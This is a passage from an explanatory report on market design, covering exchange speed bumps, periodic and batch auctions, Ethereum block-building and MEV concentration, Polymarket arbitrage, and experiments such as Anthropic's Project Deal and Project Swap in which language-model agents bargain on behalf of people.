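An exchange can also slow orders down without collecting them into batches. IEX, an American stock exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders that the exchange itself reprices, such as an order to trade at the midpoint between the best bid and ask, because IEX can update the price while a sniper's order is still waiting. It doesn't change who wins a race between a sniper and a market maker trying to cancel, because it delays both messages equally.

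An unequal delay would hold orders that take a quote but let cancellations through at once. In the earlier model of latency races, a market maker could then cancel an outdated quote before any sniper whose lead was shorter than the delay could trade on it, and competition would reduce the half-spread from 1 cent to almost nothing. But quotes would become less reliable, because a market maker could see an investor buying on another exchange and withdraw its own offer before the investor's order cleared the delay.

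Other changes in speed suggest that the effect on spreads depends on who becomes faster. Indriawan and colleagues cite a study of Sweden in which spreads narrowed by 2% after market makers gained access to a faster connection. In the US, spreads narrowed by 2.6% when rain disrupted the microwave links that some arbitrageurs used. Helping market makers and hindering snipers had similar effects, as the theory predicts. A faster exchange can also narrow spreads, which fell by 10% in Japan after an upgrade.

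### Europe's periodic auctions

European exchanges run batch auctions of about 100 milliseconds alongside continuous trading. An auction starts when an order arrives or when the system finds a possible match. These auctions grew quickly in 2018, after the EU suspended some trading in "dark" venues, which do not display orders in advance. Their share of trading on European venues rose from about 0.5% in January to 2.4% in August, then settled at around 1.7%, according to the *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

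Many firms told ESMA that these auctions reduced the influence of high-frequency traders and offered better prices. Some respondents also indicated that traders had pegged 99.9% of orders, tying their prices to quotes on other markets, and that 80% of orders traded at the midpoint of those quotes. ESMA did not measure these figures itself, but they made it doubt that the auctions were setting prices at all.

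Suppose the best quotes elsewhere are €9.99 and €10.01. Two investors who meet in a periodic auction trade at €10.00, and each saves the cent that a market maker would have earned. The market makers whose quotes determined that price receive nothing from the trade, and snipers can still pick off those quotes on the continuous market. If everyone moved to midpoint auctions, there would be no quotes to calculate a midpoint from. Europe's experience shows that investors value protection from faster traders, but it is a poor test of what batching would do as the main way of setting prices.

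ESMA proposed that auctions accepting only pegged orders face the same restrictions as dark trading. ESMA (2026) found that periodic auctions continued to grow between 2022 and 2025 while continuous trading declined. Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) put periodic auctions at 13% of trading in April 2026, compared with 52% for continuous trading on public order books. Virtu's figures may not cover the same trades as ESMA's earlier ones, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of growth.

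### The cost of delayed prices

Budish and his co-authors argue that batch auctions would end the spending on speed and lead to "narrower spreads, deeper markets, and increased social welfare" (quoted in Markets Media). Their critics mostly accept that batching would stop the speed races, but disagree with them about what investors would lose by waiting.

No trade can happen between auctions, so news that arrives just after one cannot affect a transaction price until the next. In a model by Du and Zhu (2017), more frequent auctions reduce this delay but encourage large traders to spread out their orders, which slows the movement of shares to the people who value them most. There should be one auction for each announcement if news comes on a schedule, but auctions should be far more frequent than news if it comes at random, according to Aldridge's summary.

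Twu and Wang applied this model to Taiwan. Its upper limit for the best interval, in seconds, is

16,200 / [μ(αn/2 − 1/3)]

where 16,200 is the number of seconds in the trading day, n is the number of traders, μ is the number of times news arrives in a day, and α is one minus the chance of adverse information. With 2,373 traders, 185 arrivals and α at 0.95, the limit is 0.078 seconds. The inputs are rough: Twu and Wang assumed two traders for every trade and counted a trade as news if it moved the price by more than the smallest step. Assuming more traders and more frequent news, they got 0.013 seconds. A different model, which minimises the gap between the trading price and the underlying value, gave one to three seconds.

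Even the shorter intervals would eliminate most of the races seen in London, so an exchange need not make investors wait several seconds to remove most of the value of a microsecond lead. A 10-microsecond lead would matter for about one piece of news in 7,800 with an auction every 0.078 seconds, and one in 1,300 with an auction every 0.013 seconds. Larger leads would still be worth buying, as Twu and Wang feared. A three-millisecond lead would help about 4% of the time at the longer of these intervals and 23% of the time at the shorter.

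Jagannathan (2022) also found that matching a given sequence of orders in one-second auctions produced nearly the same trades and prices as a continuous market. Traders might send different orders, however, if the rules changed.

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) is less favourable to batching. In its model, each trader gains from trading but loses something for every second of waiting. Dark pools, which hide orders until they trade, produce the largest total gain, followed by ordinary exchanges and then batch auctions. Hiding orders stops traders from delaying or rushing to get a better place in the queue. Batch auctions do worst because even the most urgent traders must wait, and because some traders stay away when they might fill only part of their order.

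The average wait is half the interval, so its total cost is

average cost of waiting per second × interval / 2 × number of traders

If waiting costs 1 cent a second, a five-second auction costs each trader 2.5 cents on average, while a 0.078-second auction costs about 0.04 cents, so the size of this objection depends heavily on the interval. In the main simulation, ordinary trading produced 52% more total gain than batching. But an average of only five traders arrived in each interval, so many of them would have had trouble finding a match.

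The ranking holds only if traders arrive at a moderate rate and adverse selection is limited. The model also assumes the same fixed cost per trade in all three markets, so it leaves out the money that firms would stop spending on speed under batching. Since Budish and his co-authors base their case largely on that spending, the model is not a direct test of their proposal. Aldridge also has a commercial interest in the answer. The survey discloses an affiliation with AbleBlox, a company developing a blockchain dark pool that does not use periodic batches.

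Batching may also help when some traders know much more than others. Aldridge cites Madhavan (1992), who showed that pooling orders can keep a market open when adverse selection would close a continuous one.

### Rules for agents buying services

A batch auction can clear identical shares at a single price, but not offers to translate a contract, which differ in quality, delivery date and reliability. A buyer's agent could still collect sealed offers until a deadline and rank them by their value to the buyer.

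Suppose one agency offers to translate the contract in two days for $200, another offers to do it in four days for $180, and each day of delay costs the client $15. Including the cost of delay, the two-day offer comes to $230 and the four-day offer to $240. The client should choose the two-day offer no matter which arrived first, so an agency gains an advantage by delivering sooner but not by replying sooner. The rule doesn't guarantee the client a large share of the surplus, because if the two-day agency guessed its rival's offer, it could charge almost $210 and still win.

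Bond dealers already work in a similar way. A customer requests quotes from several dealers and takes the best one. Aldridge describes this as a sealed-bid auction that the customer starts. But asking more dealers reveals the customer's plans, and a dealer that beats many rivals may worry that it has misjudged the price. A study that Aldridge cites found that customers in one derivatives market typically contact only a few dealers. An agent could contact hundreds of translation agencies at almost no cost, but the agencies might make more cautious offers. A deadline would matter most if agents otherwise tended to accept the first offer they received.

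When many agents want the same few items, a platform could collect their requests and assign the items together instead of serving the fastest agents first. Aldridge proposes that each agent report how much its principal cares about a few features, such as price or battery life, and that a program match people to products. In 100 simulated markets of ten shoppers each, this method left 16% of shoppers worse off than they would expect from a random draw, compared with 50% when the assignment was random. But some shoppers could do better by misreporting what they wanted, and if all the shoppers rank the products the same way, someone still gets the worst one.

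Processor time is the best candidate for an ordinary batch auction because it is fairly standard. A platform could sell the next hour's capacity once a minute at a single price, so an agent would gain nothing by reacting in a microsecond. Waiting up to a minute would rarely matter for a job that takes hours, but it could do more harm than the race to trade first when an agent is answering a customer's question.

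Pegged prices could also spread to services, for instance if sellers' agents all promised to match the lowest advertised price. As with Europe's midpoint auctions, this would work only while other sellers still set their own prices.

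## Blockchain markets: automated traders on a public record

Researchers have the London and Swedish trading records only because regulators could demand them. On a public blockchain, anyone can download every completed trade and see which address profited. Ethereum, the most studied of these blockchains, also runs programs, so an exchange on it can itself be a program. Many of the traders using such an exchange are programs too. Three kinds of automated strategy produced about 49% of trading on Uniswap, a leading exchange of this type, according to *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026).

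Most of these programs are conventional code with one narrow strategy, not language-model agents. They provide evidence on who profits when software trades with software for real money, but not on how well a language model would trade.

Blockchain records also identify traders only by address, and one trader can use many addresses. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) found that the trading firm Wintermute used 115 addresses for one type of arbitrage on Arbitrum, a faster network built on top of Ethereum. Some of the most active addresses have no known owner.

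### Trading against a formula

An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of two assets and calculates its prices from the amounts it holds. Liquidity providers deposit the assets and share the trading fees. The best-known formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

x · y = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, and $200,000 in a token that tracks the dollar. Then k is 20 million, and the price for a very small trade is 200,000 / 100 = $2,000 per ETH. A trader who buys 5 ETH leaves 95 in the pool, so the dollar reserve has to rise to 20,000,000 / 95 = $210,526. The trader therefore pays $10,526, or about $2,105 per ETH. The next small purchase would cost about $2,216 per ETH. Traders also pay a fee, typically 0.3%, which this and the following examples leave out.

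The program receives no outside information. When the price changes on a centralised exchange such as Binance, where a company matches the orders, the pool keeps offering the old price until somebody trades with it. If ETH rises to $2,205 on Binance, an arbitrageur can buy 4.76 ETH from the pool for $10,000 and sell it on Binance for $10,500. The purchase raises the pool's price to $2,205, and the arbitrageur's $500 profit comes from the liquidity providers.

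If the price then falls back to $2,000, an arbitrageur can buy 4.76 ETH elsewhere for $9,524 and sell them to the pool for $10,000, making another $476. The pool again holds 100 ETH and $200,000, but its liquidity providers have missed out on a gain. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis and colleagues, 2022) compares such a pool with a portfolio that makes the same trades at outside market prices. Here, that portfolio would have ended up with an extra $976, exactly what the arbitrageurs took.

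For small price changes, the loss is close to one-eighth of the squared percentage change, multiplied by the value of the pool. A 1% change costs this $400,000 pool about $5, and a 10% change costs nearly $500. If the price typically moves by 5% a day, the expected loss is about $125 a day. At a 0.3% fee, the pool needs roughly $42,000 of daily trading by other customers to recover that. Like Glosten and Milgrom's uninformed traders, those customers pay for the market maker's losses to people who know more. The fee also discourages arbitrageurs from trading on very small price gaps, so the real loss is somewhat lower.

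### Control over the order of trades

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Trades in a block execute one after another, each at the price set by the previous trade, so only the first arbitrageur to reach the pool gets the $500.

Order matters to ordinary traders as well. If two people each buy 5 ETH from the original pool, the first pays $10,526 and the second pays $11,696. Someone able to buy 5 ETH just before another trader's purchase and sell it just after would make $1,170, the same amount that the other trader paid in extra cost. This is called a sandwich. It creates no surplus, whereas arbitrage at least corrects a price. Both are forms of maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever decides which transactions go into a block and in what order.

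Duschang's *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* describes three parties that can share that profit. A searcher finds the opportunity and offers to pay for a good position in the block. A builder assembles a full block from searchers' and other users' transactions, then bids to have it used. The network picks a validator at random from those who have put down a deposit, and the validator usually accepts the highest bid.

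How much each party keeps depends on how much competition it faces. Two searchers who both spot the $500 will bid most of it away to the builder. Say the winner offers $450 to only one builder, and every builder's block is otherwise worth $100. That builder's block is worth $550, but it can win by bidding the validator just over $100, so it keeps nearly $450. If every builder had the same transaction, competition would push the winning bid toward $550, and the validator would collect almost everything. *Becoming Immutable* (Canidio and Pahari, 2025) describes an auction in which two builders' own bots pursued the same arbitrage. The winning builder raised its bid more aggressively and passed more of the block's value to the validator.

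Since the start of 2024, validators have received $1.36 billion (77%) for their blocks and builders have kept $404 million (23%), according to *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026). These totals include payments from ordinary users as well as searchers, and builders later return an unknown part of their share to the firms that send them transactions.

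Stock traders compete for first place by buying faster connections, while Ethereum's searchers mostly pay validators for it directly. This wastes less of the total, because a payment to a validator uses up fewer real resources than a new cable. But the liquidity providers who lost the $500 are no better off.

### Arbitrage with centralised exchanges

The most detailed accounts of searchers' profits cover trades between centralised exchanges and Ethereum's pools. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, identified 7.2 million of these arbitrages by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimated revenue of $233.8 million, about $10 for every $10,000 traded. The figures for each searcher add up to about 61% of the revenue for builders and 39% for searchers.

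| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Kept per $10,000 traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | $3.20 |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | $2.20 |
| "Kayle" | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | $3.00 |
| "Shen" | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million | $9.60 |
| The other 15 | $44.9 million | $16.9 million | $28.1 million | about $6 |

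The names in quotation marks are labels for searchers whose owners are unknown. The top three took 73% of the revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. They earned only 56% of the searchers' profits because they paid builders so much. Like the smaller proprietary traders in India, the smaller searchers made more per dollar traded, often in obscure tokens with wide price gaps and little room for large trades.

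But two of the leading searchers were largely paying their own businesses. SCP belonged to the same business as the builder beaverbuild, and Wintermute ran the builder rsync. Wintermute ranks first among searchers alone, but together with rsync it made $24 million, compared with about $78 million for SCP and beaverbuild. About $67 million of that came from beaverbuild's earnings on all the blocks it built, and the rest was SCP's profits in those blocks.

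These are upper-bound estimates for the searchers, because Wu and colleagues could not see the trades on the centralised exchange. They inferred when each searcher traded there, assumed the lowest trading fee and ignored the effect of the searcher's own orders on the price. However, private rebates from builders could raise the true figures.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how a searcher and a builder can help each other grow. In the summer of 2024, Kayle sent its best trades to the builder Titan. Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks, as a share of all such arbitrage, rose and fell with Titan's share of blocks (a correlation of 0.74), and each share helped predict the other a day later. Part of this relationship is mechanical, since a builder with more blocks will include more of any searcher's trades. It is still plausible that the two helped each other, because good trades let a builder bid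 more, and a builder that wins more often gives its searchers a better chance of trading first.

The leaders have since changed, but the market is no less concentrated. Wintermute paid about 70% of the priority fees for this kind of arbitrage in early 2026, while SCP's share fell to about 5%. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that by mid-year an address with no known owner had caught up with Wintermute, and the two together paid 83% of the fees. Fees are only a rough guide to profit, since a searcher spends more of its revenue on them when competition is close.

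### Flash loans and the value of being next

Arbitrage with Binance requires money on both exchanges. When both trades take place on one blockchain, flash loans let a searcher trade with almost no money of its own. In a single transaction, a program can borrow $100,000, buy a token in one pool, sell it at a higher price in another, repay the loan and keep what remains. If it cannot repay, the blockchain cancels every step, including the loan. The lender therefore requires no collateral and can offer capital "to rich and poor alike" (Qin et al., 2020, *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*).

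This is an extreme form of capital reuse, because the lender can lend the same money again as soon as the transaction ends. The searcher's profit no longer depends on its own wealth. Attackers can also borrow large sums this way. In one of the two early cases that Qin and colleagues studied, the attacker made about $600,000 by manipulating a price that another program relied on.

Flash loans let searchers trade without capital of their own, and to some extent this has spread the profits among more searchers. Rosenmayr and Samadi found no regular leader in arbitrage that happens entirely on Ethereum. In sandwiches, by contrast, a single searcher with a large inventory of tokens has usually paid 70% to 85% of the fees. They attribute the difference partly to flash loans and partly to the smaller sums at stake in arbitrage within Ethereum. Arbitrage within the network also yields less on Arbitrum,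 which auctions a fast lane for transactions. Profits from it would not have covered the price of the lane, while profits from arbitrage with outside markets could have.

Even when capital is free, only one searcher can trade first, so searchers have to bid for that position. In an extreme example on March 12, 2026, someone used the website of the lending service Aave to exchange $50.4 million in dollar tokens for Aave's own token, AAVE. The last step of the trade put 17,957 ETH into a pool that held only 17.65 ETH and 331.63 AAVE, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*. With a 0.3% fee, the formula x · y = k gives about 331 AAVE in return. The trader received 327, worth about $36,000. DL News' *A crypto user accidentally swapped $50m for $37,000* reports that the program that executed the trade generated a surplus of about four AAVE, which accounts for the difference.

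A trader could now get a large amount of ETH from the pool for a little AAVE. In the next transaction, a bot with a flash loan of about $29 million took out 17,929 ETH. It paid 13,087 ETH, or 73%, to Titan, the builder of the block. By the pool's formula, about $14,000 worth of AAVE would have been enough to remove that much ETH. Almost anyone could have raised that sum, so the bot was paying Titan for its transaction's position in the block.

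| Who received the money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Titan, after paying the validator | $33.6 million |
| Arbitrage bots | $12.5 million |
| Liquidity providers | $3.5 million |
| Validator | $1.2 million |
| Aave's website, in fees | $0.11 million |
| The trader, in AAVE | $0.04 million |

The figures for Titan and the validator come from Antoine's *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K* (2026), and those for the bots and liquidity providers come from Rekt. The figures total slightly more than $50.4 million because the two sources use different dollar prices for ETH.

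The validator got 3.4% of what Titan collected, far less than validators usually receive. This suggests that no other builder had the bot's transaction, since a rival collecting the same payment could have bid tens of millions of dollars for the block. The trader's loss had already happened by the time the bot's transaction ran, and neither Titan nor the bot needed to do anything to cause it. They provided very little in return, because any other bot could have corrected the pool's price moments later.

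### Concentration among builders

In late 2022, no builder produced more than 20% of Ethereum's blocks, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) calculated that the top three builders produced 85.9% of blocks and took in 86.8% of the maximal extractable value (MEV) between January 2024 and April 2025. A 2026 snapshot in Rated's *PBS Landscape* shows Titan at 50.6%, BuilderNet at 29.9% and Quasar at 15.5%.

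The snapshot implies a Herfindahl index of about 3,700, twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. This is a slight overstatement because it counts BuilderNet, which several organisations run together, as one builder. Builders' surplus, the amount left after paying validators, is more concentrated than block production. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that Titan builds about half of all blocks but keeps 80% to 85% of the surplus. That share alone would put the index for surplus above 6,400.

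Exclusive access explains much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues identified 75 sources of transactions that favoured particular builders between September 2023 and August 2025. These sources provided 71% of builders' revenue from trading. They attribute the concentration to the auction's design. A bid that falls just short earns nothing, and each block a builder wins helps it attract the transactions it needs to win the next one.

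Rosenmayr and Samadi reply that builders have to keep earning these relationships. Beaverbuild had about 40% of the market when it decided to close its own builder and move its business to BuilderNet, a shared network meant to make block building less concentrated. Several of its largest customers chose Titan instead, apparently because BuilderNet was slower and could not offer the same custom services. The episode shows that customers can leave, but many went to the largest remaining builder, so an attempt to spread the business out made it more concentrated. Rosenmayr and Samadi work for Greenfield, an investment firm with a stake in Titan's parent company.

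Some of Titan's surplus may make up for earlier losses. Builders often pay validators more than a block is worth to win market share, and Titan did so heavily in the past. Around September 2025, builders lost money on 70% to 82% of blocks, while in mid-2026 they made a profit on more than 80%. Titan has stopped paying these subsidies, as one would expect if it no longer needs them to keep its market share.

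Other blockchains have similar leaders. On Binance's chain, one builder has 46.57% of the market, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026). On Solana, the software company Jito had a near-monopoly on block building until a competitor, Harmonic, appeared in late 2025, according to Blockworks Research's *Solana’s Block Building Wars*.

Many smaller operators make money on Ethereum, where *There Will Be Spam* (2026) found that 73% of MEV bots were profitable after costs. Results were worse on Optimism and Base, two networks with much lower transaction fees. Cheap entry allowed thousands of operators there to run bots that send transactions speculatively, in the hope that an arbitrage will exist when they arrive. As a group, these bots lost money because they spent more on attempts than the opportunities were worth.

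### Arbitrage on prediction markets

On Polymarket, a prediction market that settles its trades on the Polygon blockchain, a "yes" share pays $1 if a stated event happens, and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the two always pay $1, so a trader who buys them for 48 and 49 cents makes 3 cents whatever happens.

Prices in related markets can also be inconsistent. Suppose a "yes" share on a team reaching the final costs 25 cents, and a "no" share on the same team winning the title costs 70 cents. At least one of them must pay $1, because a team that misses the final cannot win the title. A trader who buys both for 95 cents therefore makes at least 5 cents.

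*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Polymarket's trading history that traders made about $40 million from both kinds of arbitrage. The money came from people whose orders had left the prices inconsistent, although later traders benefited from the corrected prices.

The two kinds tie up capital for very different lengths of time. Polymarket lets a trader exchange a matching "yes" and "no" share for $1 immediately, so the 97 cents is available again almost at once. The 95 cents in the second example may be tied up until the final. A trader who buys matching pairs can therefore reuse the same money much more often, as long as such gaps keep appearing.

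Completed trades show only the opportunities that someone took, so *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) uses frequent snapshots of the orders on offer in basketball markets. These markets made up nearly 30% of Polymarket's sports activity in 2025. The snapshots also show how long a price gap lasts and how many shares are available at those prices. The number of shares limits what even a fast bot can earn, since a 3-cent gap on ten shares is worth only 30 cents.

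### Attempts to return the gains to traders

The simplest protection against sandwiches is to hide a trade until it is in a block. About 92% of trading volume on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges now travels by private routes instead of the public waiting area. The share of searchers' priority fees that came from sandwiches was more than 60% in early 2024 and then fell for about two years, which Rosenmayr and Samadi attribute to this protection. It rose again to between 35% and 51% in mid-2026. Users may not have been losing more, because two searchers had started bidding against each other and were paying builders more for each dollar they traded.

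Batch auctions go further by removing the advantage of position inside the batch. Ethereum's blocks already collect orders for 12 seconds, but Aldridge notes that they have no single clearing price and that the builder sees the orders before arranging them. Under one proposal in Aldridge's survey, a pool would execute every trade in a block at its price after the last trade. In the earlier example, competing arbitrageurs would push that price to $2,205, and the pool would sell about 4.65 ETH at that price instead of 4.76 ETH at an average of $2,100. The arbitrageurs' $500 would then stay with the liquidity providers.

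CoW Swap, an exchange already in operation, groups customers' orders and has specialist programs called solvers compete to fill them. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that it and similar services hold down spending on priority fees. But CoW Swap also handled the $50 million trade. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) describes how an outdated limit on computation ruled out the better quotes, which would have returned $5 million to $6 million. A solver with a better route then won two auctions in a row but never submitted the trade, and a much worse offer won the next auction. Competition between solvers helps customers only if the winner completes the trade. Even the best quote implied a loss of about 90%, so refusing the trade would have protected the customer better than any auction. Aave now blocks trades that would move the price by more than 25%, unless the user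 turns the protection off.

Rebates are another way to return the money. Some services send a user's transaction to several builders and choose one that refunds a fixed part of the priority fee, usually 90%. The refund goes to whoever supplied the transaction, often the company that runs the user's digital wallet. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that wallets generally don't pass these refunds on to users. Users of MetaMask, a popular wallet, pay an average of $1.20 in priority fees per swap, up from about $0.15 in early 2024. A 90% refund on $1.20 would be worth $1.08 to the wallet company. The company also suggests the fee, which most users accept, so it has a conflict of interest. The operator of an AI agent would have the same conflict if the agent chose the fee and the operator kept the refund.

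## Experiments in which agents bargain for people

The programs that trade on Ethereum accept or reject a pool's price. Agents built on language models can haggle in ordinary sentences, so the price depends partly on how well each agent bargains. Experiments are the best way to measure the effect of bargaining skill, because a researcher can repeat the same negotiation with a different agent on one side.

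### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco for Project Deal, a week-long market in their second-hand goods. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

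The agents traded in a workplace chat channel. A program called on them in random order, so faster agents had no advantage. On its turn, each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Participants could not step in once trading had begun.

Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Participants did not learn which run was real, or how the runs differed, until after a survey.

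In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants averaged 5.4 deals each, counting both purchases and sales. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Based on same-item price comparisons across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus earned an estimated $2.68 more as a seller and paid an estimated $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05.

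A few items showed much larger differences. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The broader estimate can also predict prices when both sides use the same model. The table starts from an item that one Haiku agent would sell to another for $20.

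| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Implied price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the seller's and buyer's effects add together. If so, having a better agent than the other side is worth about $2.50, but the price barely moves when both sides have the better agent. Anthropic warns that the estimates may overstate the model's effect if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

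The gap is wider in the raw averages. Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55, compared with $2.45 in the table. Some of that difference is probably because the raw averages don't compare the same items.

A few dollars can be most of the surplus on a cheap item. If a seller would accept $8 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $16, a price of $12 splits the $8 surplus evenly. Raising the price by $2.68 increases the seller's share from 50% to 84%.

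The extra deals are harder to interpret, because if an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the number of deals in the market stays the same. The three simulated markets averaged 199 deals, slightly more than the real one. Two of the three included Haiku agents, so the weaker model doesn't seem to have reduced trading much, though the average could hide a difference between the mixed markets and the all-Opus one. Items that Opus offered were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

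### Why participants did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The survey also showed participants their results from all four markets and asked for a ranking. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result.

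The survey is weaker evidence than it may seem that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. The average fairness rating could also have hidden lopsided deals. If one end of the scale meant that a deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, Opus's low prices as a buyer and high prices as a seller would have pulled the average in opposite directions, which could have kept it near 4 even if many deals were lopsided.

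Still, people could plausibly miss a disadvantage of this size. It was roughly $2.50 a deal, or about $14 per person over the week, and an item like a broken folding bike has no list price to compare with.

If people can't tell when their agent has struck a bad bargain, operators have less reason to provide good agents. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs. An operator could charge those customers for a strong model, use a cheap one, and keep the difference. Customers might find out only if someone repeated their negotiations with another model, as Anthropic did.

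Project Deal also gave its participants little reason to bargain hard. They were volunteers who worked together, and one asked for an agent that would not come across as a haggler. Anthropic gave them the money to spend and did not make the market especially competitive. Both models came from Anthropic, so the experiment can't show how much agents from rival companies would differ. Anthropic also sells both models and benefits if customers believe the more expensive one is worth the extra money.

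### Instructions and bargaining styles

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Items from these sellers sold for about $6 more, but the sellers had asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for these higher asking prices, the difference was about $1. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more than others. Neither difference was statistically significant, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell their items.

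The agents could follow instructions about style. One participant asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so throughout its negotiations. But Anthropic assigned only the models at random, not the aggressive instructions, so differences between the people who gave such instructions and those who didn't could hide a real effect. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

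Instructions mattered more in a competition run by researchers mostly from MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write and refine instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents, which tended to express gratitude and ask questions, reached more deals and did better overall. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. Contestants who refine their instructions probably give an agent more guidance than employees who make a remark or two in a short interview.

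Asking questions can increase the surplus when a deal involves more than price. Suppose a client would pay $30 extra to receive a translated contract two days sooner, and the rush would cost the translation agency $10. Agents that argue only about price will miss the $20 that the two sides could gain from faster delivery. An agent could find this gain by asking about the deadline.

### What agents know about their principals

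One Project Deal participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had correctly inferred his taste but lacked information about what he owned. However good the price, the second snowboard was probably worth much less to him than the first.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents knew the preferences of the people they bargained for. Employees in six offices brought in a book they wanted to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs.

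Ten books make 45 pairs, and the typical agent got about 27 of them right. Tossing a coin for each pair would get 22 or 23 right on average. Anthropic considers the agents' result surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

Suppose an agent chooses between a book worth $10 to its principal and one worth $4. If it chooses correctly 61% of the time, its choices are worth $7.66 on average. Choosing at random would average $7, and always choosing correctly would average $10, so with the information from the chat the agent achieves only 22% of the possible improvement. Real agents may do better when the books differ greatly in value, because a large difference in taste is probably easier to detect than a small one.

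Project Swap's markets fell short of the best possible outcome mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because the agents traded badly. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal.

A stronger model may help one participant get a popular book before another, but if neither agent knows which participant would enjoy it more, the book can still go to the one who would enjoy it less. Better information about preferences would increase the total gain. It would also favour an operator that already has years of a customer's purchase records and messages, since a rival that rents the same model would still lack that history.

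### Strong and weak agents in simulated sales

Project Deal compared two models from one company, while *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine from OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. They ranged from GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. Every model bargained with every other model, and with a copy of itself, over a set of 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property.

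Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The agents could agree on a price, give up, or keep talking for up to 30 rounds.

The table uses 39 cases that all the listed pairs completed successfully. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was one of the strongest negotiators.

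| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Property dominates the last column, because the average payment was about $1.4 million. The discounts are a better guide to ordinary purchases.

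Using a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. This may be partly because two strong agents settled at about 94% of the retail price, so a buyer with a weak agent could lose only another 6% of the retail price before paying it in full. A seller with a weak agent could lose its entire profit margin, or more if it sold below cost.

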